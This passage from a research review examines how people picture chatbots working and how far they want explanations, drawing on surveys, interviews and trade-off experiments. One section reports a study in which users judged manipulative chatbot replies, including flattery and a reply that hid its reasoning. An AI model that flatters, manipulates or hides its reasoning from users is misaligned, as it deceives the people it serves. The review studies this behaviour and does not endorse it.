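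The two remaining beliefs involve questions on which experts disagree. Lin lists "stochastic parrots" as a misconception, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the most accurate picture in their study. These uses are compatible because Zhang and colleagues apply the phrase to how a model generates text, and Lin objects to drawing conclusions from this about what a whole product can do. The original critique also held that models stitch words together without reference to meaning. Connecting a model to a database makes its answers more accurate, but doesn't settle whether that claim about meaning is right.

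Some researchers defend harsher descriptions. In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) call language models "bullshit" machines because, in their view, the models lack self-awareness and knowledge about the world. The term comes from philosophy, where it means speech that is indifferent to the truth. Lin counts "bullshit generators" among the slogans that turn into folk theories when people treat them as a complete account. Lin's own view, that models have a functional kind of understanding but not a human kind, is also contested. Survey researchers can therefore fairly mark "it finds the exact answer in a database" as wrong, but there is no agreed answer for "it understands my question".

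Lin also finds folk theories in publishers' rules on AI, but sometimes takes this criticism too far. For example, the Association for Psychological Science warns that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this encourages readers to see the models as mere text generators and to forget that a product can check its output against sources. But the warning is true as written, and an author could follow it without holding any theory of how the models work.

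### Holding several pictures at once

People often combine explanations that seem incompatible. For *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users from their own network. Most were designers or computer scientists, and the participants rated their technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average. The researchers asked how a chatbot works, where its information comes from and what it resembles, then had participants think aloud while they searched with one. One participant had heard that the system calculates the probability of the next word from its training data, but then described it as finding resources "in this database" and assembling a response from them.

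People use the two statements to answer different questions. They learn next-word prediction as a general fact about the technology, but it is little help when they wonder where a particular claim came from. The idea of a database at least gives them a source for the claim. Most of the participants could describe the overall mechanism correctly, but few could use it to explain a single search, and 11 of the 16 were unclear about how the data, the model and their question combine to produce a response.

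How a person thinks of a language model can also change with the task. *The teachers are confused as well* (2024), an interview study in computing education, found that people thought of language models as a writing tool, a coding tool or an information tool. A student may treat a chatbot as a ghostwriter for an essay and as a reference book when checking a date.

Users' answers also depend on what the interviewer asks. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) had 21 people in the United States go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, stopping just before the final step, and then draw where their data went. The drawings centred on companies and booking services. With Gemini, four participants thought the chatbot itself handled the booking, four thought it only passed their details to Google, and four saw no difference between Gemini and Google.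 The first group did not extend their trust in Google to the chatbot, while the second did. Someone could hold any of these views and also see the chatbot as a super searcher or a stochastic parrot.

When a chatbot searches the web only for some questions, users are right to have two pictures of how it produces answers. The difficulty is knowing which one applies to the answer on the screen.

### When people say that a chatbot "thinks"

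Users often say that a chatbot "thinks", "knows" or "wants" something, but the words alone do not show what they believe. "It thinks I shouldn't take ibuprofen" may just mean that the answer advised against it. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study of how people use chatbots for news, some participants used such language only as a mental shortcut, while for others it seemed to add to their confusion. The speaker's expectations are more revealing. Someone who assumes that the chatbot would have mentioned any doubts is treating it as a mind that can have doubts and report them.

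For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 mostly young people pairs of chatbot replies, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. Some participants took flattery as the system's attempt to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group agreed that the system has no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. The researchers suggest that people who see intentions may lower their guard, as they would with a friend, and that people who see only text prediction may miss subtle manipulation. They did not test either idea.

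Shi and colleagues also asked who was to blame for each manipulative reply. For one that hid its reasoning, 13 participants blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Those who blamed the model may have done so without believing it has intentions. One explained that the model "might have bias", which is a reasonable thing to say about a statistical system.

Conversation encourages people to see a mind in a chatbot. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, people interpret a chatbot's replies with the same mental abilities they use to talk to each other, so a few natural-sounding answers can be enough. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found in an experiment that how the models are presented also affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. But conversation cannot be the only cause. In interviews for Di Lodovico's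 *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?* (2025), 20 people tried to explain the output of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures and does not chat, and they also ascribed a variety of mental states to it.

Experience seems to matter most when a chatbot produces nonsense. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which users with a computer science background, or long practice with language models, treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny or frightening.

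## How many people say it matters to understand the process?

Nearly three-quarters of US adults say it is important for people to understand what AI is, but we found no representative survey that directly measures whether chatbot users want to know how a chatbot produces its answers. Several surveys come close by measuring how strongly people say they want a system's workings explained, but each covers only part of what a user might want to know.

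### What the 73% agreed with

In June 2025, Pew asked a representative sample of 5,023 US adults how important it is, looking ahead, "for people to understand what artificial intelligence (AI) is". *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% said extremely important, 37% very important, a fifth somewhat important, and 6% not too important or not at all important. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points.

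More educated adults were more likely to say that understanding the process matters. Of those with a high-school education or less, 63% called it extremely or very important, compared with 74% of those with some college, 83% of those with a bachelor's degree and 86% of those with a postgraduate degree. The gap was smaller for "extremely important" alone, at 31% of the least educated group and 44% of the most educated. The combined figure barely varied by age, ranging from 72% to 75% across age groups.

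The education gap may be as much about attitudes to learning as about AI, since people with more education are probably more inclined to think that everyone should understand an important new technology. People with postgraduate degrees were also more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI (60%, compared with 38% of those with a high-school education or less). Kennedy and colleagues report each group separately, so their figures do not show whether education would still matter among people who use AI equally often.

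The question is also only loosely related to next-token prediction. It is about "people" rather than the respondent, and someone could agree that the public should understand AI while feeling no need to learn more. It is about understanding what AI is, for which a short definition might be enough. It also covers all of AI. Pew Research Center's questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), shows that online respondents had just read a description of AI as designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, with no mention of chatbots. At most, then, the 73% reflects the importance people place on general knowledge of how AI systems work, and many respondents may have been thinking of schools, jobs or fake videos.

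The same survey also asked how important it is "for you to be able to tell" whether pictures, video and text come from AI or from people, and 76% said extremely or very important. This result is similar to the one for the public, but the two questions differ in topic as well as in whom they concern, so comparing them doesn't establish whether people care as much for themselves as for the public. Spotting a fake picture protects someone from being fooled, and it doesn't require knowing how the program made it.

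In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 2,605 chatbot users how often they use chatbots, how confident they feel, how much they enjoy it, what they use them for, and whether chatbots make them more creative, productive or informed (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). None of the published questions is about whether users know or care how a chatbot produces its answers, though Pew has held some questions back for later release.

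The 2,502 people who did not use chatbots rated five possible reasons for not using them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of the chatbots' accuracy for 45%, and not knowing how to use them for 29%. Not understanding how chatbots work was not on the list, so the survey can't show whether it stops anyone from using them.

### Wanting to see the company's instructions

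The clearest support for disclosure comes from *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a small study of system prompts. Some time after July 2025, Neumann, Pi and Singh used Prolific to recruit 109 people who had used conversational AI, and asked whether they wanted insight into system prompts. Of the participants, 67.9% said yes, 21.1% said it depends and 11% said no.

Participants could then tick any of ten reasons for wanting this and ten against. On average they chose about five reasons in favour. The most popular was to feel confident that the system is being transparent about how it works, which is close to wanting transparency for its own sake. The next two were practical. Participants wanted to understand what the AI can and cannot reliably do, and to know what it is restricted from doing. A system prompt can help users learn about the restrictions, but it is a poor guide to reliability,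 because a company can instruct a model to be accurate without making it so.

On average, respondents chose fewer than two reasons against disclosing the chatbot's instructions, and over half saw none. The main objections were that disclosure would give users too much information and be impractical. One option was "I just want the AI to work". Those who answered "it depends" often said they would want to see the instructions when the chatbot handles sensitive data or gives legal, medical or financial advice, but not for routine requests. Others became curious only when the chatbot refused a request they thought was innocent.

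Most participants wanted some disclosure of system prompts, though many also saw risks. Given a list of general arguments against publishing the prompts, 73% accepted that attackers could use the text to get around safeguards, and 57% accepted that it could help people misuse the system. One participant said that transparency might be a problem for the company but not for the user.

The 97 people who had not ruled out disclosure also chose when they would like it. About 60% picked their first use of a chatbot, 55% picked system updates, and 55% picked a settings page. For each moment they picked, they chose a format. The full system prompt made up 27.0% of these choices and a summary 22.8%. The paper's detailed counts show that these are shares of 333 choices, about three and a half per person, although its overview presents them as shares of participants. At least 25 people wanted the full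 prompt, since 25 chose it for the settings page. For the start of a new chat, a summary was more popular than the full prompt.

A sample of 109 leaves a wide margin of error. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.679 × 0.321/109) ≈ 0.088,

or about nine percentage points either way. The share who definitely want transparency would then be somewhere between 59% and 77%.

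This calculation covers only random sampling error, and it assumes that the researchers drew participants at random from all users, which they did not. Everyone in the sample had signed up to take online surveys for pay and was fluent in English. Two-thirds had a university degree, and 44% used AI at least daily. Of the participants, 43% already knew that system prompts exist, and another 45% had suspected something of the kind. Recruiting more people in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not the bias in who was sampled.

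The survey itself may also have raised demand for transparency. Before answering the question about it, participants had read real instructions from Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. They had also divided 100 points among possible risks, one of which was that the instructions might put the company's goals before the user's needs. After half an hour of these tasks, a person is likely to want to see the instructions. Asking in this order is defensible, because people can't have a considered opinion about something they have never heard of. But it means the 67.9% describes people who, unlike ordinary users, had just been taught about system prompts.

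Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over system prompts, most often by setting preferences or choosing from ready-made options. Only 8% said they wanted no influence but would like to know how the company had designed the prompt. Many people in this sample may have wanted to see the prompt so that they could get a chatbot that suited them better.

### Knowing when a chatbot is unsure

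Besides the interviews with eight users, *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026) reports a May 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least monthly. Respondents imagined using a chatbot to research ten topics and rated how important it would be to know when the chatbot "is not confident in its response".

The answers varied widely by topic. Of the respondents, 79% rated this knowledge important for health or medical advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial decisions. The figure was 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and trip planning, 58% for relationship and family advice, and 42% for role-playing and games. The same people rated every topic, so differences between respondents cannot explain the 37-point gap between health and games. People care most about a chatbot's uncertainty when a wrong answer could hurt them. Such situations are common. In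 Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 42% of chatbot users said they use chatbots for medical advice.

The survey is better evidence about ordinary users than the system-prompt study is, but it has limits. YouGov's respondents volunteer for its panel. Everyone in the sample used AI, but the researchers matched it to the age, gender, race and education of all US adults. Frequent AI users tend to be younger than average, so the sample probably contains too many older users. Four of the six authors also list Meta, which runs its own chatbot, as an affiliation. These limits probably don't explain the large difference between topics.

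The wording probably raised all the figures somewhat. A notice that a chatbot is "not confident" sounds like a warning, and few people would turn down a warning about bad medical advice. The question also didn't define confidence, and the eight interviewed users disagreed about what it means. Someone could want the warning without any interest in how the system works out its confidence.

Respondents did not seem to miss such help much. When asked whether chatbots provide enough information to judge if a response is trustworthy, 10% said very much, 31% quite a bit, 43% somewhat, and only 16% a little or not at all. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was also one of the least common ways they checked answers. Some may never have thought of it, and others may doubt the rating would be useful.

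### The same wish, asked about in different ways

People tend to rate nearly everything as important when they rate things one at a time, so a high rating for one kind of information is weak evidence that they value it more than another. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, participants rated thirteen values for the design of system prompts, from privacy to environmental sustainability, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). The average ratings ranged from 3.3 to 4.7, all above the midpoint of the scale.

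Far fewer people select each feature when they have to choose between them. In Smith and colleagues' health scenario, ordinary users could pick up to three of six features and picked about 2.5 on average, so random choices would have given each feature about 42%. Only sources and explanations did much better. An indication of confidence got 39%, slightly below chance, although 79% of YouGov's respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health. The system prompt got 9%, although 68% definitely wanted insight into it when asked about it alone.

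The form of the question probably explains much of these gaps, but it can't explain all of them. The surveys had different participants, and those who wanted to see the system prompt had spent much longer learning about it. The health scenario also favours sources, because a medical page is more useful for checking a claim about ibuprofen than a company's instructions about tone. The instructions might matter more in a conversation about politics. One participant in the system-prompt study said they would be very curious about ideological shaping in answers on politics or psychology.

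Concrete examples can raise the figures too. In February 2024, Pew Research Center asked 10,133 US adults whether programs such as ChatGPT need to credit the sources they rely on. *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources* reports that 54% said yes, 14% said no and about a third were not sure. When the question described a program summarising information about the US population, 60% said it needed to credit its sources. When the question described text that matched a journalist's work nearly word for word, 75% said so and 19% were unsure. Part of the increase arises because copying a journalist seems unfair, while summarising population figures does not. The answers therefore reflect what people think authors are owed as well as what readers want to know.

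The five surveys differ so much in what they asked, and of whom, that their percentages do not belong on a single scale.

| Survey | Respondents | What the question asked | Kind of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | 5,023 US adults, June 2025, representative | How important is it for people to understand what AI is? | How AI works in general, at most | 73% extremely or very important |
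| *Who Controls the Conversation?* | 109 AI users from 19 countries, after July 2025, not representative | Do you want insight into system prompts? | The company's instructions | 68% yes, 21% it depends, 11% no |
| *When Should I Trust This?* | 1,000 monthly AI users in the US, May 2025, matched to US adults | How important is it for you to know when a chatbot is not confident? | How likely the answer is to be wrong | From 42% (games) to 79% (health) |
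| Smith and colleagues | 250 ordinary users, October 2025 to April 2026, not representative | Which three of six features would be most useful for a health question? | Several kinds, in competition | 74% sources, 66% explanation, 39% confidence, 9% system prompt |
| Pew Research Center | 10,133 US adults, February 2024, representative | Do AI programs need to credit their sources? | Where the information came from | 54% yes |

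None of these surveys separately measures whether people want to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer. The ambiguous "explanation" item in Smith and colleagues' survey comes closest.

### What people bring up themselves

Surveys ask people about topics they may never have thought about. Researchers can avoid this by studying complaints that users make unprompted. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and model families, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to identify the risks that users described and sort them into seven categories from a US government framework for managing AI risk.

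Of about 32,300 risks, 1.23% (roughly 400) were complaints about explainability, meaning how a system works and why it produced an output. Wrong or unreliable answers made up 58.39% (nearly 19,000).

The 1.23% figure understates interest in the process, because related complaints went into other categories. "Accountable and transparent" made up another 16.35% of complaints. Some of these concern users' understanding of the system, such as complaints that chatbots seem misleadingly human or that companies do not make clear what their products can do. Others do not, such as those about a hard-to-find app icon or unanswered support emails. The share of complaints about not understanding chatbots, broadly defined, must therefore be between 1% and 18%.

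The labels are also least certain for rare categories. Li and colleagues checked the program against 200 entries they had coded by hand, and its category matched theirs for 87% of them. At a rate of 1.23%, a random 200 entries would include only two or three about explainability, too few to show how accurately the program labels them. If it put even a small fraction of the reliability complaints into this category by mistake, or missed many entries that belonged there, the 1.23% could be off by a large factor, though it would still be far below 58%.

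Some users preferred not to know. One supposed that an average user wants a summary and not "the entire thinking logic". Another liked to imagine ChatGPT as a shapeless, spider-like intelligence and did not want to learn its true form, because the mystery was part of the pleasure. (The researchers paraphrased users' comments so that nobody could trace them.) Other users said they needed an explanation only when a lot was at stake and they had to verify the answer, much like the participants who gave conditional answers about system prompts.

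Li and colleagues conclude that many users seem indifferent to a model's internal reasoning as long as its output is useful. The evidence that users rarely complain about not understanding this reasoning is stronger than the evidence that they don't care. People complain about what they notice, and a false citation is easier to notice than a missing explanation. Users who believe that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database think they already have an explanation. Users who complain about wrong answers may also want to know what went wrong, even if they don't say so. However, 31 of the 51 Reddit communities in the study were devoted to AI or to particular chatbots. If understanding the process were a pressing concern for many users, it should have been easy to find people discussing it there.

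Pew's June 2025 survey also let people raise the issue in their own words. In it, 57% of respondents rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and about half of these, chosen at random, explained why. The most common theme was the loss of human skills and connections (27%), followed by harm to accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%) and criminal or other harmful uses (11%). Kennedy and colleagues do not report a lack of understanding among the main themes, although it may explain some of the worry about control. The question was about dangers to society, so people had little reason to mention what they would like to know about their own chatbot.

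In both sources, understanding the process is rarely what people think of first. This is compatible with 73% calling it important, since people can value something they seldom think about.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

In all but one of these surveys, people could ask for more information without giving anything up, and in the exception they gave up only other information. Research on AI that makes decisions about people is a harder test, because systems that people can understand are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand a system's decisions. The participants, who were not experts, valued interpretability across a variety of applications, regardless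 of how accurate or autonomous the AI was, but they gave accuracy priority. They considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce.

Whether people put accuracy ahead of explanations can depend on what the system is used for. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days considering this trade-off. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. In two healthcare scenarios, the jurors favoured accuracy. In two scenarios outside healthcare, they valued explanations as much as accuracy, or more. Jurors who favoured accuracy cited the effects of decisions on individuals and society, and more efficient services. Those who favoured explanations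 thought people could learn from them and do better in future.

A jury of 36 is too small to show much about how the whole population would vote. But the jurors had five days to hear evidence and argue, so their preferences were better informed than quick survey answers. Those preferences also complicate the chatbot survey's finding that people most want to know about uncertainty when their health is at stake. Someone may want a warning about a doubtful medical answer and still prefer an accurate system that cannot explain its answers over a less accurate one that can.

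An older study put numbers on the exchange. In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), participants saw predictions based on three datasets and could take each one either from a "black box", a model whose workings people cannot follow, or from a simple rule they could read. The survey showed the estimated accuracy of both. The researchers measured the cost of choosing the rule as a relative loss,

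(accuracy of the black box − accuracy of the rule) / accuracy of the black box.

About 80% of participants accepted a loss in accuracy of up to 4% to use a rule they could follow instead of a black box. If the black box is right 80% of the time, a 4% loss means the rule is right 76.8% of the time. At least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%, which would bring its accuracy down to 60% in the same example. So most people would give up a little accuracy to understand the process, and a substantial minority would give up a lot, a split that an average would hide. However, participants were making predictions on a survey page and lost nothing if they were wrong.

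In *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), finance professionals ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The study used the rankings to start a discussion and did not analyze them statistically, so it gives no percentage to compare with those from other studies.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose one from each pair. The systems varied at random in six features, including whether a human took part in the decision, whether the applicant got an explanation, and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10% or 30%, for example). The researchers can then estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a system, averaged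 over the other features. This lets them compare the effects of explanations and errors on the same scale without asking anyone to rate either.

The title of the hiring experiment raises a question that also applies to chatbots, which is whether people want an explanation for its own sake or to help them catch mistakes. People who want explanations only to catch mistakes should want them less as systems become more accurate, and a good warning about uncertainty might serve them just as well. Greater accuracy won't satisfy people who feel entitled to know how a system treated them. The evidence mostly suggests that chatbot users want to catch mistakes. They care more about explanations when errors have serious consequences, and when they have to choose, they choose sources, which they can check. They may have less reason to feel entitled to an explanation than job or loan applicants, who are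 subject to a decision, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen can ignore the answer.

The trade-off involved in getting an explanation is also different for chatbots. No company offers the public a choice between an opaque chatbot and a slightly less accurate one that anybody can understand. A user who wants to know more about an answer mainly has to spend time opening sources or reading a longer reply. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* said they would click on a source, but probably not when in a rush, because checking the information would be extra work.

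## Do engineers and other technical users want to know more than other people?

People who build AI products are more likely than ordinary users to say that understanding how a system works is one of the things that matter most to them. But the two groups rate the importance of various kinds of information almost the same, and in one survey people with a computer science background wanted fewer explanations of ordinary software than others did. Definitions of "technical" also differ between studies. Some use a person's degree or job, and others use technology affinity, which is self-reported interest in technical systems and ease with them. Pew found that better-educated Americans more often think it important for people to understand AI, but this is weak evidence about engineers because it groups them with all other graduates.

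### Curiosity, need and the ability to use an explanation

Technical people may want to know more because they are more curious. Someone who likes taking devices apart may want to know how a chatbot chooses its words even when they have no practical use for the answer. If so, technical people would want more explanation than others of any system they do not already understand, even one they use only in their spare time, and they would be willing to make an effort to get it.

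Another possible explanation is that technical users need the knowledge for their work. When a pharmacy's chatbot leaves a drug off the ibuprofen list, a programmer has to find out whether the system prompt, a retrieved page or the model itself caused the omission. If need explains the difference, people without technical training should want to know as much as the programmer does once their jobs depend on a model, and the same programmer should want to know much less when using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

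Technical people may also get more out of the same explanation. A chart of which input tokens most affected an answer means little to someone who has never heard of a token. If unfamiliar terms cause the difference, it should shrink when the explanation is in everyday language.

Affinity scores are a poor way to test whether technical users are more curious, because the scores partly measure curiosity. The questionnaire in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), an experiment on another subject, has nine statements for participants to agree or disagree with. One is "I try to understand how a technical system exactly works". Another is that it is enough for a system to work and "I don't care how or why". People who agree with the first and reject the second get a high score. If they then say they want to know how a chatbot works, they have largely answered the same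 question twice. A technical degree or job is a better measure, although curious people are probably more likely to choose one.

### Less explanation of ordinary software, about as much of AI

The clearest comparison of AI with other software comes from a survey at LMU Munich. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, asked 116 people about 14 applications. Nine used AI: online search, social media, multimedia platforms, shopping recommendations, navigation, self-driving cars, predictive policing, robotics and personalised medicine. The other five, which did not rely on AI for their main functions, were file managers, web browsers, email, office programs and programs for editing images and other media.

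Participants read a short description of each application, then rated statements about how well they understood it and how interested they were in explanations. The statements came from a scale that Weber, Hußmann and Eiband had developed in *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability* to measure demand for explanation. They developed it because nobody knew how this demand differed between fields, kinds of application and groups of users.

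Demand for explanations was high for all 14 applications. People with low technology affinity wanted explanations of AI and of ordinary software equally. People with high affinity, and especially those with a computer science background, wanted fewer explanations of ordinary software but about as many explanations of AI as everyone else.

Developers may want less explanation of conventional software because they already understand it. A programmer who knows quite well how a file manager works has little reason to ask for an explanation, but may still be more curious than the average person about things they do not know. Weber suggests that conventional and AI software are equally opaque to most users, so whether a program contains AI makes little difference to them. Developers can usually work out how conventional software behaves from their training, with help from debugging tools and logs.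 Their training is less useful with AI, because developers did not write the rules that produce its behaviour, so they want as much explanation as other people do.

The ratings also do not show whether the two groups want the same explanation. A programmer and a nurse might both strongly agree that they would like to know more about a navigation app, but the programmer might want to know how it weighs traffic data, and the nurse why it gave her a bad route.

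"About as many" is a loose result, too. Weber describes the pattern in words and gives no averages for the groups. Suppose that the 116 people had split evenly into 58 technical and 58 other participants. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two averages would then be

1.96 × √(1/58 + 1/58) ≈ 0.36 standard deviations.

If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, technical people's ratings could have differed from others' by about a third of a point in either direction on the five-point scale without the survey reliably detecting it. If the two groups were unequal in size, the survey could have missed a larger difference. Participants came from university mailing lists and contacts with professional developers, and about half were students, so even the less technical ones may have been unusually comfortable with computers. The survey covered 14 applications, none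 of which was a chatbot.

### What builders choose when they have to choose

Smith and colleagues' survey, which does cover chatbots, included 94 "builders" as well as the 250 ordinary users. The builders were technical developers and members of teams that put generative AI into products. All respondents chose which two of six things matter most to them when they use generative AI tools. Builders were significantly more likely than ordinary users to choose understanding how the tool works (p < 0.001). Ordinary users more often chose being able to trust that the output is accurate.

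Accuracy and privacy were the two most popular choices in every group, ahead of understanding even among builders. Everyone had to make exactly two choices, so a group that chose accuracy less often had to choose something else more often. Builders may have good ways to check an answer, such as running the code they asked for, and so have less need to choose accuracy, which would free a choice for understanding. Understanding therefore ranks higher among builders' priorities than among other users', but builders may not want it more strongly.

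When Smith and colleagues asked respondents to rate 13 kinds of information one at a time, the groups were hard to tell apart.

| | Ordinary users (250) | Builders (94) |
|---|---|---|
| Average importance of 13 kinds of information, from 0 to 100 | 82 | 84 |
| Chose sources among the three most useful for a simple factual question | 72% | 48% |
| Average share who said their AI tool provides each kind of information | 47% | 65% |
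| Knew of model cards (developers' published descriptions of a model) | 32% | 76% |
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% |

The two-point gap in importance is small and could be due to chance. The gaps in the last three rows, which cover what people know of or can find, are much larger. An ordinary user and a builder may both want to know how a chatbot works, but the builder is much more likely to know where to look.

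The factual question was where the magnetic north pole is. Builders had no professional reason to care about this more than anyone else, and the groups differed clearly only in how often they chose sources. Explanations were among the three most popular choices in every group. If builders were generally more curious about how answers come about, they should have chosen explanations more often here. However, the explanation offered was a brief statement that the chatbot had reviewed several sources and chosen the one with the strongest scientific consensus. This would hardly satisfy someone curious about how a language model works, and a builder might well doubt that it was true.

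When the builders then imagined choosing a model for their company's customer chatbot, the share who wanted a clear statement of what the model should and should not be used for rose from 15% to 38%. The share who chose at least one item about oversight or documentation, such as training data, independent audits or comparisons with other models, rose from 56% to 77%. They chose explanations less often. The same people answered both scenarios a few minutes apart, so differences in curiosity between people cannot account for the shift. It fits the idea that people want whatever knowledge their task requires, although the wording of the options also changed between scenarios.

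Of the 400 respondents, 126 rated themselves highly on coding and AI expertise and 94 were builders, so at least 32 of the self-rated experts were not builders. Comparing people by job may therefore understate a difference that comes from technical knowledge. It could also overstate the effect of that knowledge if the difference comes from having a product to build.

### Who would make an effort to find out?

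*Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) cites earlier research that found people tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation. To avoid this bias, its survey used open questions about times when people had needed an explanation of the software they use.

Another remedy is to ask how much trouble people would go to to learn more. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) did this in interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The interviews took place in July and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so they show attitudes to an earlier kind of AI. The researchers chose people with varied knowledge of AI and of birds. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, eight knew the basics or had some experience with it, and five used, studied or worked with it in their daily lives.

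Participants first went through a list of questions about the app, from the data behind it to why it had identified a particular bird. For every question, nearly all said they knew the answer or were curious about it. Then the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out. One participant said, "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way", and nine others felt much the same. Some would listen to a podcast, or read documentation if it was easy to find. One participant did not want to know at all, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

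The researchers describe six people as more strongly motivated. Three of them develop AI systems for a living. Two of those three would have contacted the app's developers, and the third wanted to talk to an engineer or experiment with the data. The other three had moderate knowledge of AI and an exceptional interest in birds. They wanted to know, for example, how the app handles mockingbirds, which imitate other species. But one of these bird enthusiasts was also among the ten who would not go out of their way to learn more, and another said they would never have thought to ask why the app gave a particular answer.

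Three of the five AI experts were thus in the motivated group, compared with three of the other 15 participants. With so few people, this could easily be chance. If knowledge of AI made no difference, and the six motivated people were spread at random among the 20, at least three of them would be experts with a probability of

[C(6,3) × C(14,2) + C(6,4) × C(14,1) + C(6,5)] / C(20,5) = 2,036 / 15,504 ≈ 0.13,

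where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The interviews suggest that experts are more willing to make an effort, but do not establish it. They do show that technical interest is not the only source of such willingness, since a passion for birds could have the same effect. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a patient with a rare disease who wants to know exactly where its medical answers come from.

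Five participants had tested the app's limits by playing it sounds that were not birdsong or by changing a recording and watching how the result changed. Three of the five were in the group that knew least about AI. These three would not have gone out of their way to learn the system's technical details, but they had found a practical way to learn when it fails. A survey that measures curiosity only by interest in technical details would count them as uninterested.

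People at all levels of knowledge wanted information that would help them use the app. Eight wanted it to show how confident it was, including two from the least knowledgeable group and three experts. Others wanted to know what kind of photo would give a better result. The groups differed most clearly in what they would do with an explanation. Three experts wanted to use it to give the developers feedback and help improve the app, while participants in general wanted to know when to trust a result or how to become better birdwatchers.

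For larger samples, a survey can ask about effort directly. *What Do End-Users Really Want?* (2022), a study of a health app, measured participants' technology affinity and asked how much time they would spend understanding an explanation, from less than one minute to more than five. This is a better test than asking whether explanations are important, because it asks people to weigh an explanation against their time. But people can still spend much less time on an explanation than they say they would.

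### Programmers and designers ask about the task in front of them

Much of what programmers want to know about an AI system is also practical. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), Sun, Agarwal and colleagues held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff at a large technology company. Participants saw real output from AI models that write code, complete it or translate it between programming languages. They then listed the questions that an imaginary software engineer would want to ask about the system.

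The most common questions, about 16% of the total, were about input, such as what the model can work with and how specific a request has to be. Questions about what it can produce came second, and questions about how it works in general came third. The next three categories were the quality and speed of the output, ways to improve it, and options for controlling the model. Questions about why the model had produced a particular piece of code ranked only seventh out of 11 categories, and questions about training data ranked eighth.

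Programmers fairly often ask how these systems work. Some of their questions were about the basic process, and one group wanted to know whether the model copied code from websites or generated it. Even professionals can be unsure whether a model looks things up, as the misconceptions of programmers who use chatbots also suggest. Other "how" questions served an immediate purpose. Participants wondered how the model would handle variable types when translating from Java, which fixes them in advance, to Python, which does not. A programmer needs to know this to judge whether the translated code is safe to use.

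The workshops can't show that programmers ask more questions than other people, because participants were there to think of questions and nobody outside the company took part. The researchers also preferred volunteers who had worked with AI, as 40 of the 43 participants had. The order of the question categories is more informative than the number of questions. The programmers most often wanted to know what to give the system, much as the birdwatchers wanted to know how to take a better photo.

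Designers help build AI products but often have no background in computer science, so they are a useful test of whether the need to know comes with the job or with technical training. For *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 people who design how users interact with software. Each had to use a model that summarises text to help people on a social network understand articles before sharing them. The designers received the model's documentation and 20 examples of its input and output.

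The designers wanted to understand the model so that they could generate ideas and discard risky ones, adapt the design to situations where the model works less well, tell users what they needed to know about it, and argue for users' interests within their own teams. To adapt the design, for example, a designer might show no summary for a satirical article if the model tends to summarize satire as fact. That requires knowing in detail when the model fails, but not how it computes a summary. The researchers call this a "designerly understanding", which links what a technology can do to its value for users. They concluded that fixed documentation was not enough and that designers also needed to try out the model and question it.

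Liao and colleagues did not compare designers with other people, and their task gave participants a reason to want information. Even so, the study shows that people can want to know a lot about a model for their work without wanting a deep technical explanation. A survey question about whether people want to know "how the system works" may miss this, because a designer could answer no and still want many examples of the model's mistakes.

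### Technical experience and the use of explanations

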